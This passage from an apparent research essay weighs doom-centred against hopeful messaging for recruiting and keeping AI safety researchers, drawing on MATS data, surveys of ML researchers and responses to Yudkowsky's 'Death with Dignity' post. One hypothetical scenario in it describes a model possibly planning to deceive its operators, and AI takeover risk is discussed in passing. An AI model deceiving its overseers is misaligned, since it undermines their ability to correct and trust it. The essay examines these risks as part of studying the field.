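The paper also has a footnote for readers who work in AI safety, which says that early warnings of mortal danger moved them all to action and that this makes them unusual. A political campaign needs millions of supporters, so it should care about the average response, but a recruiter might need only one listener in a thousand. An extinction message that bores 999 people and persuades the last one to retrain as an alignment researcher is a successful recruiting tool, even though it would fail a public message test.

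### What the studies leave unmeasured

None of these studies counted how many people applied for an AI safety job or course, changed career, or were still doing the work years later. Most measured opinions within minutes of a message. The participants were mostly people who take online surveys for money, and few of them could have joined the field soon even if they had wanted to. (The reactions of machine-learning researchers, who could, come later.)

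The messages tested also don't closely resemble the ones people in AI safety argue about. No experiment compared a doom-centred message with a positive vision that gave the same account of the danger, and none tested the effect of receiving a frightening message every week for a year. The experiments give some evidence that doom-centred messages lower confidence in safety work, but they don't test whether this keeps people out of the field or makes them leave.

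### A trial of recruitment messages

A training programme that already emails students every year could run part of the missing experiment cheaply. It would send each student one of four emails, chosen at random. All four would include the same description of the programme, the same honest statement of how dangerous the staff think AI is, and the same warning about how hard it is to find a job afterwards. Only the opening would differ. One would open with the danger, another with a good future that safe AI could bring, and a third with a project that a recent trainee had completed and what came of it. The fourth would start with the description.

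The programme should write several versions of each opening, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually good paragraph. Staff who select applicants should not know which letter each applicant received.

Suppose 2% of students who get the plain letter apply. With 10,000 students per letter, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.6%. If the programme admits a tenth of applicants, and half of those are still in AI safety three years later, the numbers shrink quickly:

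| Stage | Plain letter | A more effective letter |
|---|---|---|
| Students emailed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Apply | 200 | 260 |
| Join the programme | 20 | 26 |
| Still in AI safety after three years | 10 | 13 |

A gap between 200 and 260 applications is informative, but a gap between 10 and 13 people could easily be chance. The programme would have to email about 200,000 students per letter to detect the second gap reliably. The trial could therefore show which letter recruits best, but not which produces the most lasting careers.

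Comparing only the people who joined, to see which letter's recruits stayed longest, could be misleading because the letters may attract different people. If the letter about a good future appealed more to students with wealthy parents, they might stay longer because they could afford to, which would look like an effect of the letter itself.

A second random assignment, after people join, would avoid this. For a year, some trainees might get a monthly talk about the latest forecasts of catastrophe, while others would get one about an obstacle to safe AI, the ways people are trying to overcome it, and what the world could look like if they succeed. With about 170 trainees in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share still working in the field after three years. Trainees talk to each other, so the organisers would have to give everyone in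 the same class the same talks, which means they would need more trainees. Even 340 is a lot for such a small field, so several programmes would have to combine their results over several years.

The organisers should follow each person for five years after they join. Once a year they would ask whether people still work on AI safety and for how many hours, how exhausted they are, whether they think the work helps, and whether they feel able to do it. They would also ask for each person's p(doom), and whether they feel hopeless about the rest of their lives as well as about AI. They would ask people who had left why they did. Burned-out people may be the least likely to answer, so the organisers should also check public profiles to see who is still in the field.

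People who expect superintelligence in three years may find five years a long time to wait for results. But it would be clear within weeks which letter brought in the most applications, and the first annual survey could show whether the talks were changing how people felt about their work.

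## What draws people into AI safety research

Until someone runs trials like these, the main evidence about why people join AI safety is their own accounts. These are even harder to interpret when some reasons for joining also improve an applicant's chances of getting in.

MATS is a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with mentors in AI safety research. Its application form asks people to rank the risks from AI, and MATS scores how closely each ranking matches its own. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that in summer 2026, mentors shortlisted 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. High scorers may have been better candidates in other ways. But if most MATS fellows worry about the same risks, part of the reason may be that mentors tended to choose applicants who already did. Applicants also have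 an incentive to describe the motives they think the programme wants.

In a 2025 survey, MATS asked former fellows what they had gained from the programme. Of the 123 who replied, 32 credited it with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Successful alumni were probably the most likely to reply. MATS did not ask why fellows had applied, but an ambitious student could foresee all of these benefits before applying and want them without feeling either hope or dread about AI.

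Money also matters to some fellows. The MATS stipend was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and 30% of the alumni MATS surveyed said they would have taken part without it. The other 70% may have cared just as much about AI risk, since people without savings can't work for free.

### The good future and the danger as motives

For one staff member at Nonlinear, an AI safety non-profit, the good future that AI could bring is a large part of the field's appeal. As a child she wanted to save the world like a superhero. She later worked on global health, where even an outstanding career might have cut infant mortality in one country by a percent or two. In animal welfare, she was crushed by the thought of how much suffering would remain whatever she did. AI safety revived her childhood ambition, because a superintelligence that shared human values could end poverty, war and disease. It also made her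 feel better about the causes she had set aside, since such an AI could deal with those too.

She addressed her account of her motives to people who accept the case for AI safety but don't feel moved by it. It therefore suggests that a vision can energise people who are already convinced, but not that it can convince others. She is also motivated by fear that a badly aligned superintelligence could kill her and everyone she cares about.

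The danger is more prominent in *Are we cooked?*, a student's account of a workshop that Harvard and MIT student groups held in March 2026. Such workshops are for people who have already shown interest, usually by joining a university reading group. In one session, a speaker from Anthropic asked the audience how likely AI was to kill more than a billion people under various scenarios. The student had arrived believing that the world would not end within five years. By the flight home, they thought superintelligence might come within a few years, and that if it did, people would be "very cooked". The student called this "a big motivation" for working on the problem.

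The same student immediately wondered whether research could help, or whether it was better to scream for regulation. In Witte's fear-appeal model, the threat had grown and the response efficacy of research looked doubtful. The student looked for a different action rather than avoiding the subject, which is what the model predicts people will do when they feel helpless. They still planned to go to graduate school, partly because they believed researchers could work out what happens inside AI models, and partly, they suspected, because they would enjoy the life. For a few days after the workshop they felt alone, which they described as more reflective than depressing.

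Danger also motivated the experts who signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with signatories, all of whom had serious concerns. Their concerns varied, but nearly all came from the fact that nobody knows what is going on inside the most advanced models. But signing a letter takes only a few minutes and doesn't commit anyone to a new career.

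### Which introductions machine-learning researchers liked

Machine-learning researchers already have many of the skills that technical AI safety needs, so they are valuable recruits. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, showed about 28 of them the same eight introductions to AI safety in the same order. They had selected these researchers at random from authors at three leading conferences. The participants rated how much they liked each introduction, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

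| Overall rank | Author | Subject | Place in reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | How AI systems change in kind as they grow | 3 |
| 2 | Vael Gates | What about 100 AI researchers think of safety arguments | 7 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | Why language researchers should take safety seriously | 2 |
| 4 | John Schulman | Common misconceptions about alignment | 8 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell | A short overview of the alignment problem | 1 |
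| 6 | Paul Christiano | The main directions in alignment research | 6 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | How training could produce a misaligned model | 5 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | Why AI that seeks power could be an existential risk | 4 |

Items next to each other in the ranking may not differ at all. Steinhardt's posts scored 5.7 out of 7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, and a reader calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 29% of the time. That calculation treated the two sets of ratings as coming from different people, so it may have understated the evidence for a difference. The viewing order may also have affected the ratings. Participants saw Cotra's essay straight after Carlsmith's talk, so if the talk annoyed them, they may have rated the essay lower.

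In their written comments, the researchers often said they disliked philosophical arguments and a focus on existential risk, which Gates summarised as "an emphasis on fears". They wanted empirical evidence and to hear from AI researchers. Yet the introductions by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith are popular among effective altruists. People who already work in AI safety may be choosing introductions that would have persuaded people like themselves.

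### Tone, content or the author's standing

Several readers who discussed *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* on LessWrong thought the participants who complained about fear were objecting to the claims themselves, so a gentler tone might not help. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. One reader pointed out that an article on an unrelated topic could have won, because nobody asked the researchers whether they now took AI risk more seriously. Another guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real field.

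Gates's talk, which is about existential risk throughout, is the best evidence that researchers will listen to a discussion of the subject. But the participants knew that Gates was running the study and had not yet paid them. Gates doubts that this affected their responses much, because they seemed happy to criticise.

Another reader suspected that the authors' standing explained the results, because a bold claim sounds deep from a respected colleague but speculative from a stranger. They suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that standing seemed important, but did not expect to have the money or enough access to researchers to test it. Standing can't be the whole explanation, since Gates, who is not an AI researcher, came second, while Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, came sixth.

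Each introduction has one author, one subject and one tone, so the study can't separate the three explanations. But the top three introductions are all about machine learning or the people who do it, while the bottom two argue that a technology that did not yet exist could be disastrous.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to an experiment on tone. Most of his 111 AI experts were academics, and about 10% of the people he emailed took part. He randomly gave each expert one of four readings: the same piece by Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article with no mention of existential risk. The experts found Russell's piece the most convincing, but none of the readings changed their opinions by a statistically significant amount. The vivid scenario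 did no better than the news article.

Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so a vivid warning might still help or harm moderately.

In Field's survey, 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 42% thought human-level AI was too far away to worry about. The least worried tended to know the least about safety research, and Field suggests that ignorance of the arguments causes some of the scepticism. The causation could also run the other way, because people who aren't worried have less reason to read about safety.

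People can agree that researchers should be concerned without being ready to change jobs. In interviews with 97 AI researchers in early 2022, Gates asked about working on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested. This probably overstates the interest, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had dismissed the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested said that it wasn't their problem, that their skills lay elsewhere, or that they would need to see examples of the danger in existing systems.

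When Gates contacted the participants again five or six months later, 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. The study had no comparison group, and people may exaggerate to please an interviewer they liked. Still, the participants' answers suggest that many sympathetic researchers lack a suitable problem to work on, and a warning or a hopeful vision doesn't give them one by itself.

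### Recruiting that feels like religion

Some academics disliked how people in AI safety recruited. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics were suspicious, as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe".

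In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 people who work on AI safety, some of whom suggested reasons the field puts outsiders off. Two thought that terms like "p(doom)" and references to Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction alienated people and made the community seem like a cult. Four thought that too many people deferred to a few leaders. Another four said that some of the field's voices were too extreme or too strange. Krueger, another interviewee, thought the field was too timid and argued that sentences like "AI might take over" get attention and make the concern clear. Everyone McLean interviewed was at least partly convinced of the risk, so these are mostly insiders' guesses about how outsiders react.

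The same material can also attract people. According to Transformer, many prominent researchers say that fan fiction and Yudkowsky's warnings shaped their decision to join the field. A recruiter who dropped everything that professors find odd might lose some of the students who like it.

A hopeful message can sound religious too. One reader told the Nonlinear staff member that she sounded as if she were worshipping a god and trying to summon it when she described an AI morally better than humans. So replacing dread with hope might not reassure someone like Saphra. Plain language and papers in ordinary academic venues might be more reassuring.

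### The field grew while its message was grim

AI safety grew quickly after 2022, while some of its best-known figures were predicting extinction. That would be surprising if doom drove people away. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the field at 400 full-time jobs in 2022 and 1,100 in September 2025. Technical jobs doubled from 300 to 600, while non-technical jobs, including policy and advocacy, rose from 100 to 500. These figures are one person's estimates.

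Applications have also grown. MATS received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 1,184 four cohorts earlier, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. Two of the cohorts in between each attracted fewer applicants than the one before. In 2025, Transformer reported a roughly twentyfold increase over three years. Most of that increase presumably came in earlier cohorts, unless the two sources counted applications differently.

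MATS made about 120 offers in summer 2026, roughly one for every 18 applicants. With this much competition, the number of jobs in the field reflects employers' funding as well as the appeal of the work. A recruiting message could double the number of applicants without adding any researchers, although it might improve the quality of those selected.

AI safety publishing has grown even faster. Safety papers rose from 1.0% of accepted papers at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2022 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only two of the conferences. An AI model identified the safety papers by title and abstract. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had an identifiable link to a safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. The search missed some links, but most of the growth evidently came from researchers outside the AI safety community, many of whom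 may never have read a forum post about AI, whether gloomy or hopeful.

Several other changes since 2022 could explain the growth:

- **More capable models.** ChatGPT made powerful AI seem much less far-fetched. Better models also made the research easier to do. Evan Hubinger, one of McLean's interviewees, said that a few years earlier there had been no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do.
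- **Money.** The foundation Coefficient Giving has given over $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, Transformer reported in 2025. Governments hired people too. By the count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and their American counterpart employed 135 people on AI safety in 2025. None of these bodies existed in 2022, so they account for nearly a fifth of the new jobs.
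- **Salaries.** OpenAI's median technical employee earns about five times as much as the average computer science PhD student, according to Transformer. A student who wants to do research and pay off a loan may choose a safety team at an AI company for that reason alone.
- **Fashion.** Prominent scientists' warnings have made the news since 2023, and safety is now a popular subject in computer science departments. Saphra and a co-author explained the rush into one branch of it by noting that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza."

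*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016.

The growth therefore shows that large numbers of people still wanted to join despite years of grim public statements. It doesn't show whether the statements attracted them, or how many other people the statements put off. The message wasn't uniformly grim either, since Amodei's hopeful essay appeared midway through the period.

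### Recruiting people to build AI

Positive visions might attract people who want to build powerful AI rather than people who want to make it safe. The Nonlinear staff member describes being in awe of the idea of building something smarter and better than human beings. Someone who shares that feeling could just as easily apply for a job training bigger models.

The history of the leading companies gives this objection some support. Transformer reports that in the early 2010s, people who hoped to build highly intelligent AI for humanity's benefit joined DeepMind. But worry about the dangers also helped create these companies. McLean writes that safety was a stated primary concern when OpenAI was founded, and that Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, has said safety was a large part of his motivation. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not taking safety seriously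 enough.

Five of McLean's interviewees thought it was probably bad that these three companies exist. Competition between the companies may bring dangerous AI sooner and tempt each to cut corners. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, compared the situation to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Another interviewee thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because releasing ChatGPT gave the public and policymakers experience with AI.

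If it was a mistake to found AI companies with safety as part of their purpose, warnings about AI's dangers share the blame with visions of its benefits. The two probably worked together. Founders would not have made safety part of a company's purpose without seeing danger, and they would have had little reason to build AI without also seeing benefits. A recruiter who adds a bright future to a frightening talk might therefore give listeners the same mix of fear and hope that led those founders to build AI.

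Advocates of positive visions can reply that a vision can make safety a condition. The Nonlinear staff member says that AI could end poverty if people manage to align it, and Amodei's essay describes what happens if everything goes right. But OpenAI's founders also said they cared about safety, so stating the condition is not enough to keep people from building more powerful AI. What the speaker asks the audience to do probably matters more. A student who hears about cures for disease and then gets a list of unsolved safety problems and the groups working on them has an obvious next step that doesn't involve making AI more powerful.

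*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 85 technical safety staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, out of 620 in the whole field. A student who joins one of these teams becomes an AI safety researcher, but her work may also make her employer's products safer to sell and so help it compete. People who disagree about whether these companies should exist will therefore disagree about whether recruiting her was a success.

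### Programmes that recruit by hope

To promote positive visions, the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme runs The Existential Hope Podcast, where scientists, founders and philosophers describe good futures that technology could bring. Peter Diamandis, whose XPRIZE Foundation runs competitions with large cash prizes, is the guest on the episode *AI learned to be a villain from Hollywood*. He recently launched a $3.5 million competition for optimistic science fiction, and Foresight offers to put entrants in touch with scientists who can help.

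Diamandis argues that science fiction has long influenced what people invent, from submarines to smartphones, and that nearly all stories about AI are dystopian. He also wants to train AI models on new stories, because he thinks models learn bad behaviour from stories about evil AI. This could work even if the new stories persuaded no one to become a safety researcher.

Few recent episodes of the Existential Hope Podcast are mainly about AI safety. Topics have included how the whole world could reach Swiss living standards, whether dating an AI could improve people's relationships, and how AI could help farm animals. Some episodes do connect a vision of the future to safety work. In one, a neurotechnology researcher argues that devices that read brain signals could help AI learn what people value. In another, the co-founder of the School for Moral Ambition explains how his organisation helps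 people leave prestigious careers to work on neglected problems, including tobacco control and changing how the world produces food.

Download figures or the number of entries for the prize would show that people enjoy hopeful stories, but not that the stories change careers. Anyone testing that would have to decide beforehand which careers count. A listener who left a bank to join a brain-implant company would be a success for a programme about the future in general, but would not help AI safety.

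## The "Death with Dignity" post of 2022 and the replies to it

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI, which he had co-founded, was adopting a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, so people should help it die with slightly more dignity. The post attracted more than 500 comments, and three years later people were still writing essays about how to live with forecasts like his.

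Yudkowsky illustrated his forecast with a story in which research into what happens inside neural networks goes fairly well, and someone at DeepMind warns that a new model may be planning to deceive its operators. Managers ask what they can do about it, and nobody knows. They continue because the warning is uncertain and rival companies are close behind. Yudkowsky thought that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world a year or so later.

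He more or less agreed with doomists that it was too late to prevent the catastrophe, but he still wanted people to work on the problem. He argued that humanity would die with more dignity if somebody had at least given that warning, and with more still if the companies had listened. When an imaginary questioner asked whether dignity meant giving up a hopeless fight, he called the idea ridiculous.

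### Which parts were a joke

The date confused people, and so did the last answer in the post, where Yudkowsky tells a questioner that of course it is all an April Fools' joke. A colleague at MIRI later clarified, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's endorsement, that only the title and that answer were jokes. MIRI had not given up, the colleague wrote, but Yudkowsky really was that pessimistic and did recommend the mindset. He was speaking loosely when he put humanity's chances at 0%.

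Jeffrey Ladish (2022) replied within weeks in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had often talked about dying with dignity in late 2021, so the idea predated the post. But Yudkowsky's colleagues did not all share his forecast. Five MIRI researchers surveyed about the risk a year before the post gave estimates ranging from 66% to 98%.

### Counting survival in bits

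Yudkowsky wrote that people may struggle to stay motivated when doubling humanity's chance of survival only takes it from 0% to 0%. He proposed measuring progress differently. A project would earn "dignity" according to how much it raised humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, then:

log odds = log₂(p ÷ (1 − p))

The odds are p ÷ (1 − p). A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and a 0.1% chance means odds of 1 to 999. Doubling the odds adds one unit, called a bit, to their base-2 logarithm, whatever the odds were before.

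| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds, in bits | Chance after one doubling of the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −10.0 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.2 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +3.2 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

The project in the first row doubles the odds of survival, which looks like nothing when measured in percentage points. Ten such doublings would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 51%. Yudkowsky told readers not to get their hopes up, because he expected a handful of projects to add a few bits each, further bad news to make things look even worse, and then everyone to die.

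Even a commenter who disagreed with most of the post's factual claims liked this measure, because it lets optimists and pessimists agree on how useful something is. Suppose a breakthrough makes an optimist lower their p(doom) from 20% to 10%, while a pessimist goes from 99% to 98%. Each has gained roughly one bit, though they seem to disagree about how much the breakthrough helped. Another reader compared the optimist and pessimist to two survivors of a plane crash at sea who know that land is to the west. One thinks it is just over the horizon and the other thinks it is a thousand miles away, but they can agree on how far they have swum and that they should keep swimming west.

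The measure is flawed as a guide to decisions. One reader compared a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble that is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The gamble is better, with a 0.55% chance overall, but anyone who maximises average log odds will refuse it, because on that scale it is equivalent to a guaranteed chance of only about 0.32%. The answer in the thread was that people should care about the actual probability in the long run and use bits as a short-term guide, while the chances are low and more opportunities are likely to come. This is similar to how a gambler reasons when she stakes a fraction of her money each time so that she can keep playing.

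### A goal small enough to reach

According to the clarification, Yudkowsky himself found the mindset fairly motivating. It let him work on improving the odds without becoming attached to the idea of the improvements adding up to success. He recommended it as a guard against self-deception to people who shared his pessimism.

Ruby, a LessWrong writer, later suggested how the mindset might motivate people while keeping them honest. In a footnote to *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (Ruby, 2025), he recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of success. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's forecast can't honestly have that much confidence in a plan to save the world, but might well have it in a plan to add a little dignity, for instance by training three good researchers. In expectancy-value terms, this raises the expected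 chance of success by changing what counts as success, without changing the forecast. The 70% figure comes from one person's memory of a remark, so it is weak evidence about psychology, but the mechanism is plausible.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought humanity had about a 50% chance of survival, and had burned himself out to some degree by doing so. Once he considered the situation nearly hopeless, he allowed himself some time off. This makes sense on his measure, since one bit adds over 160 times as many percentage points at 50% as at 0.1%. His account doesn't fit the idea that doom wears people out and hope protects them. It suggests that people who think success is within reach may push themselves too hard, and that a grim forecast can be a reason to rest.

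### What readers said the post did to them

Some readers were badly upset. One wrote that the post had brought them to tears, and asked for guidance on coping. The climate activist from Scientist Rebellion was replying to this request. Another wrote that they couldn't face reality without feeling awful and were going drinking. A third couldn't understand why anyone had upvoted the post, since it wouldn't make them happier or more productive.

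The effect most relevant to the field was on a leading alignment researcher. Ladish, defending his reply in the comments, said the researcher had told him the day before that their motivation had suffered. The account is second-hand and anonymous, and the researcher blamed Yudkowsky's constant talk of how every plan would fail, not this post alone. Ladish was sure the effect was real but unsure how large it was.

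Other readers reacted in the opposite way, and at least two decided to work on alignment because of the post. One had also just read a technical report whose proposed solution seemed unworkable, and concluded that nobody knew what to do. This reader set aside four days that month to think about the problem, but expected it to remain a hobby because they knew of no suitable organisations in Europe. The other decided that they couldn't leave the problem to the experts. They were rather pleased to have a chance to help save the world, and did not find the post demotivating.

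Fear-appeal research suggests an explanation. These two readers had assumed that capable people had the problem under control, so the news that the experts were failing made their own help seem more necessary. To the leading researcher, the same news meant that years of their own work had been useless. A single message can therefore make one person more convinced that they are needed and another less convinced that they can succeed.

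Another reader said that the thought of their family dying soon made them want to leave a well-paid job and look for a way to prevent it. But if they found that the chance of success was literally 0%, they would probably go into art.

The comments don't show whether the post encouraged or discouraged more people. A student who read it and chose another career had no reason to leave a comment. People who did comment described their mood or plans within days of reading, and the thread doesn't record what they did afterwards. The votes don't help either, because readers upvoted for different reasons. Several valued the honesty, one had seen a private draft of Yudkowsky's arguments and found it extremely informative, and one wanted to give him a hug.

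Ruby's *Slow Guide* mentions that the post appeared in the same month as Google's powerful language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. A researcher who became gloomier that April may have been reacting to the technology rather than to the post.

### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's forecast for the sake of argument, along with the goal of raising humanity's log odds of survival, but he objected to the name and the mood. When he searched the internet for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill people ending their lives, which he did not find inspiring.

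His alternative, "playing to your outs", comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win. If you will lose next turn unless you draw one particular card from the 40 left in your deck, you have only a 2.5% chance of drawing it. You should still play as if you will, because otherwise nothing you do will matter. For AI safety, Ladish thought that playing to your outs would mostly mean looking for outs, such as promising research ideas, exceptional people, or policies that might gain time.

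He insisted that this was Yudkowsky's strategy with a different mindset. He also wrote that thinking about a glorious future for humanity helped him get up each morning. This is direct testimony that a positive vision can sustain someone who already does this work and expects to lose. But he said he was very confident only that "dying with dignity" was bad for him. He was less sure that his own phrase would suit people like him, and less sure still about everyone else.

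Commenters objected that nobody knows what could save humanity from AI, whereas a Magic player knows which cards are in the deck. They warned that someone who bets everything on the one out they can see may ruin others they haven't noticed, and that a hundred people doing this independently may get in each other's way. One reader compared the situation to tidying up all the code in a program because you don't know where the bug is. This favours generally useful work, which "dignity" describes better than "outs" does.

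The comparison with a game may also encourage recklessness. In Magic any win is better than any loss, so no sacrifice is too great if it helps a player win, but in life a drastic action that improves humanity's chances by 0.02 percentage points may not be worth the harm it does. One commenter added that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to find than one that solves alignment, so the harm done by a few readers who drew the wrong lesson could outweigh the good done by many who drew the right one.

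Ladish replied that most violent or crazy plans are stupid and wouldn't work, and that people drawn to them tend to be bad at carrying them out. He gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example isn't very reassuring, because the attack killed more than a dozen people. He made a better point when he argued that having too few people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than having too many dangerous ones. He admitted that he didn't know of any outs and was working on things that an out would probably require, which in practice sounds very much like collecting dignity.

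One reader found both framings useful. A period of mourning and acceptance in 2017 had been important for them, but they didn't want to feel that way every hour while working. They thought people who had already absorbed Yudkowsky's warnings would often work better day to day if they thought about outs.

### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky disagreed with the forecast and argued in *Success without dignity* (Karnofsky, 2023) that humanity could avoid an AI takeover even if it handled the problem badly. He thought the default assumption should be that humanity might get by on luck, and he had heard no decisive argument against it.

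Karnofsky did not mean this as a reason to relax, because he thought that things could go many different ways and that extra effort is most valuable in that situation. He placed humanity nearer the middle of the table than the top row on Yudkowsky's scale. Right after making this point, he felt obliged to link to his advice against burnout, presumably because people who believe their effort could change the outcome find it hard to stop, as Yudkowsky said he had.

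Readers can switch from "dignity" to "outs" without changing any of their beliefs. Karnofsky's view, however, is a claim about the world, so a researcher who finds it cheering still has to ask whether it is true before adopting it.

### May a community choose its framing for morale?

The case for positive visions depends on the fourth premise, that speakers can change their framing without misstating the risk. Yudkowsky had two worries about people who try to keep their spirits up.

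One was about lying to others. If safety researchers exaggerated how much hope there was to attract money and recruits, their statements would no longer be informative, and nobody would have a reason to believe them if a real chance appeared later.

The other was about comfortable assumptions. A researcher may reason that her plan only works if AI progress slows down, but everyone is dead otherwise, so she might as well assume a slowdown. Later she meets another unpleasant fact and assumes that away too. If she makes three independent assumptions, each with a one in five chance of being true, her plan applies to less than 1% of the possible futures, although each step seemed reasonable. Yudkowsky thought people who do this rarely count their assumptions.

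Ladish shared this worry, and replied that a player can know she will probably lose and still look for a way to win. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 1% can truthfully speak of either "dying with dignity" or "playing to your outs", so choosing between them for the sake of morale isn't lying. The fourth premise holds at least in this case.

But two framings with the same probabilities can still lead people to different plans. "Outs" draws attention to the futures in which humanity wins, which makes it easier to slip into comfortable assumptions. "Dignity" helps prevent that, but it may discourage people from planning at all. An organiser choosing between them should therefore check what people go on to do, as well as how they feel and whether their p(doom) has changed.

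The grim framing was not more accurate either. Yudkowsky wrote that a doubling would take humanity from 0% to 0%, and someone who took this literally would conclude that nothing could help. On his own scale, the log odds of a true 0% are minus infinity, and no number of doublings can improve them, whereas 0.1% is ten doublings away from an even chance. His rounding hid this difference, which he had introduced the measure to show. It could have decided the career of the reader who would go into art if the chance was literally zero.

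The joke at the end also seems inconsistent with his principles. He had told readers to live in reality however sad it was, but he let a nervous questioner believe that none of the post was serious. He then said that people should decide what to believe by working out what is true, which showed attentive readers what he meant. Many readers missed it, and a commenter who later defended MIRI's honesty still called the post needlessly confusing.

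The colleague who wrote the clarification also said in their discussion that pessimistic views should not face stricter standards than optimistic ones. This seems right, and it means that pessimists should be as clear as optimists. Both can state an estimate, say how sure they are, and describe the attitude that helps them. Listeners can then keep the estimate and try a different attitude. This is easier for one person than for a community, because any slogan a whole movement adopts will depress some members and make others careless.

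### MIRI finds another route

MIRI's leaders kept working after 2022 but changed what they worked on. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) reported that its top priority was now public communication and policy change. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

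The hope came from the public and policymakers, who took warnings about extinction more seriously after the release of ChatGPT than MIRI had expected. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article for TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. By MIRI's account, the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year, MIRI's chief executive attended a forum at the US Senate, where the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their p(doom).

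MIRI still considered its new plan very unlikely to work, but more likely than the alternatives. In psychological terms, its leaders had gained hope without optimism, because they had found a route to their goal. This also fits Yudkowsky's advice to keep working within a grim reality to be ready if something unexpectedly goes right. Ladish could equally say that MIRI had spotted an out and played to it.

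This new hope was of little use to people doing technical research. One commenter on the announcement predicted that MIRI would achieve little in politics but would succeed in putting people off alignment work. Someone at MIRI dissented in a footnote, arguing that the organisation was best at research and should hire more people to do experiments. Both worries are about response efficacy. Campaigners can act on the message that only a global halt can save humanity, but to alignment researchers it implies that their projects will probably come too late.

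MIRI (2025) gave the same account of its strategy in April 2025, and its book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out later that year. The title is as frightening as anything in the 2022 post, but it implies that people can survive by not building superintelligence. The 2022 post offered no action that Yudkowsky expected to work. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a representative pointed out that the organisation had never tried anything like the book and its publicity before, so donors could use the result to judge how well it handled unfamiliar work.

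### Living with the forecast three years later

Ruby's *Slow Guide* describes living with a similar outlook. He compares it to having a terminal illness that everyone he loves has too. He had once expected technology to let people live for thousands of years, and that positive vision made the forecast more painful for him because he had more to lose. He had also recently become a father, and did not know whether his daughter would reach adolescence.

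Like Yudkowsky, Ruby puts truth before comfort. He tries to tolerate painful emotions without fighting them, and finds that they then fade into the background more often. He refuses to distract himself deliberately or to take heart merely because "there's a chance", but he still enjoys good meals, music and time with his child. He thinks people should work harder when their efforts have more traction and spend more time on other things when they have less.

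He keeps working partly to create "space for miracles", meaning he tries to leave humanity better placed if one of his assumptions is wrong. He guesses the chance of things going well through luck might be 3% or 5%, but says he doesn't know. He also thinks giving up would feel worse than carrying on.

One commenter worried that the attention to doom resembled a compulsion. They suggested that Ruby spend a few minutes in private imagining that p(doom) was close to zero, much as a therapist might ask someone with obsessive thoughts to practise letting go of them. This doesn't seem to break Ruby's rule against comforting falsehoods, because someone who knowingly imagines a safe world as an exercise deceives nobody and can return to their original estimate afterwards.

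## Burnout, despair and leaving the field

One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum claims that burnout and depression in AI safety usually come from a lack of hope, not from overwork. The writer knows many people who took weeks or months off and had the same problem when they came back, and concludes that fatigue wasn't the cause.

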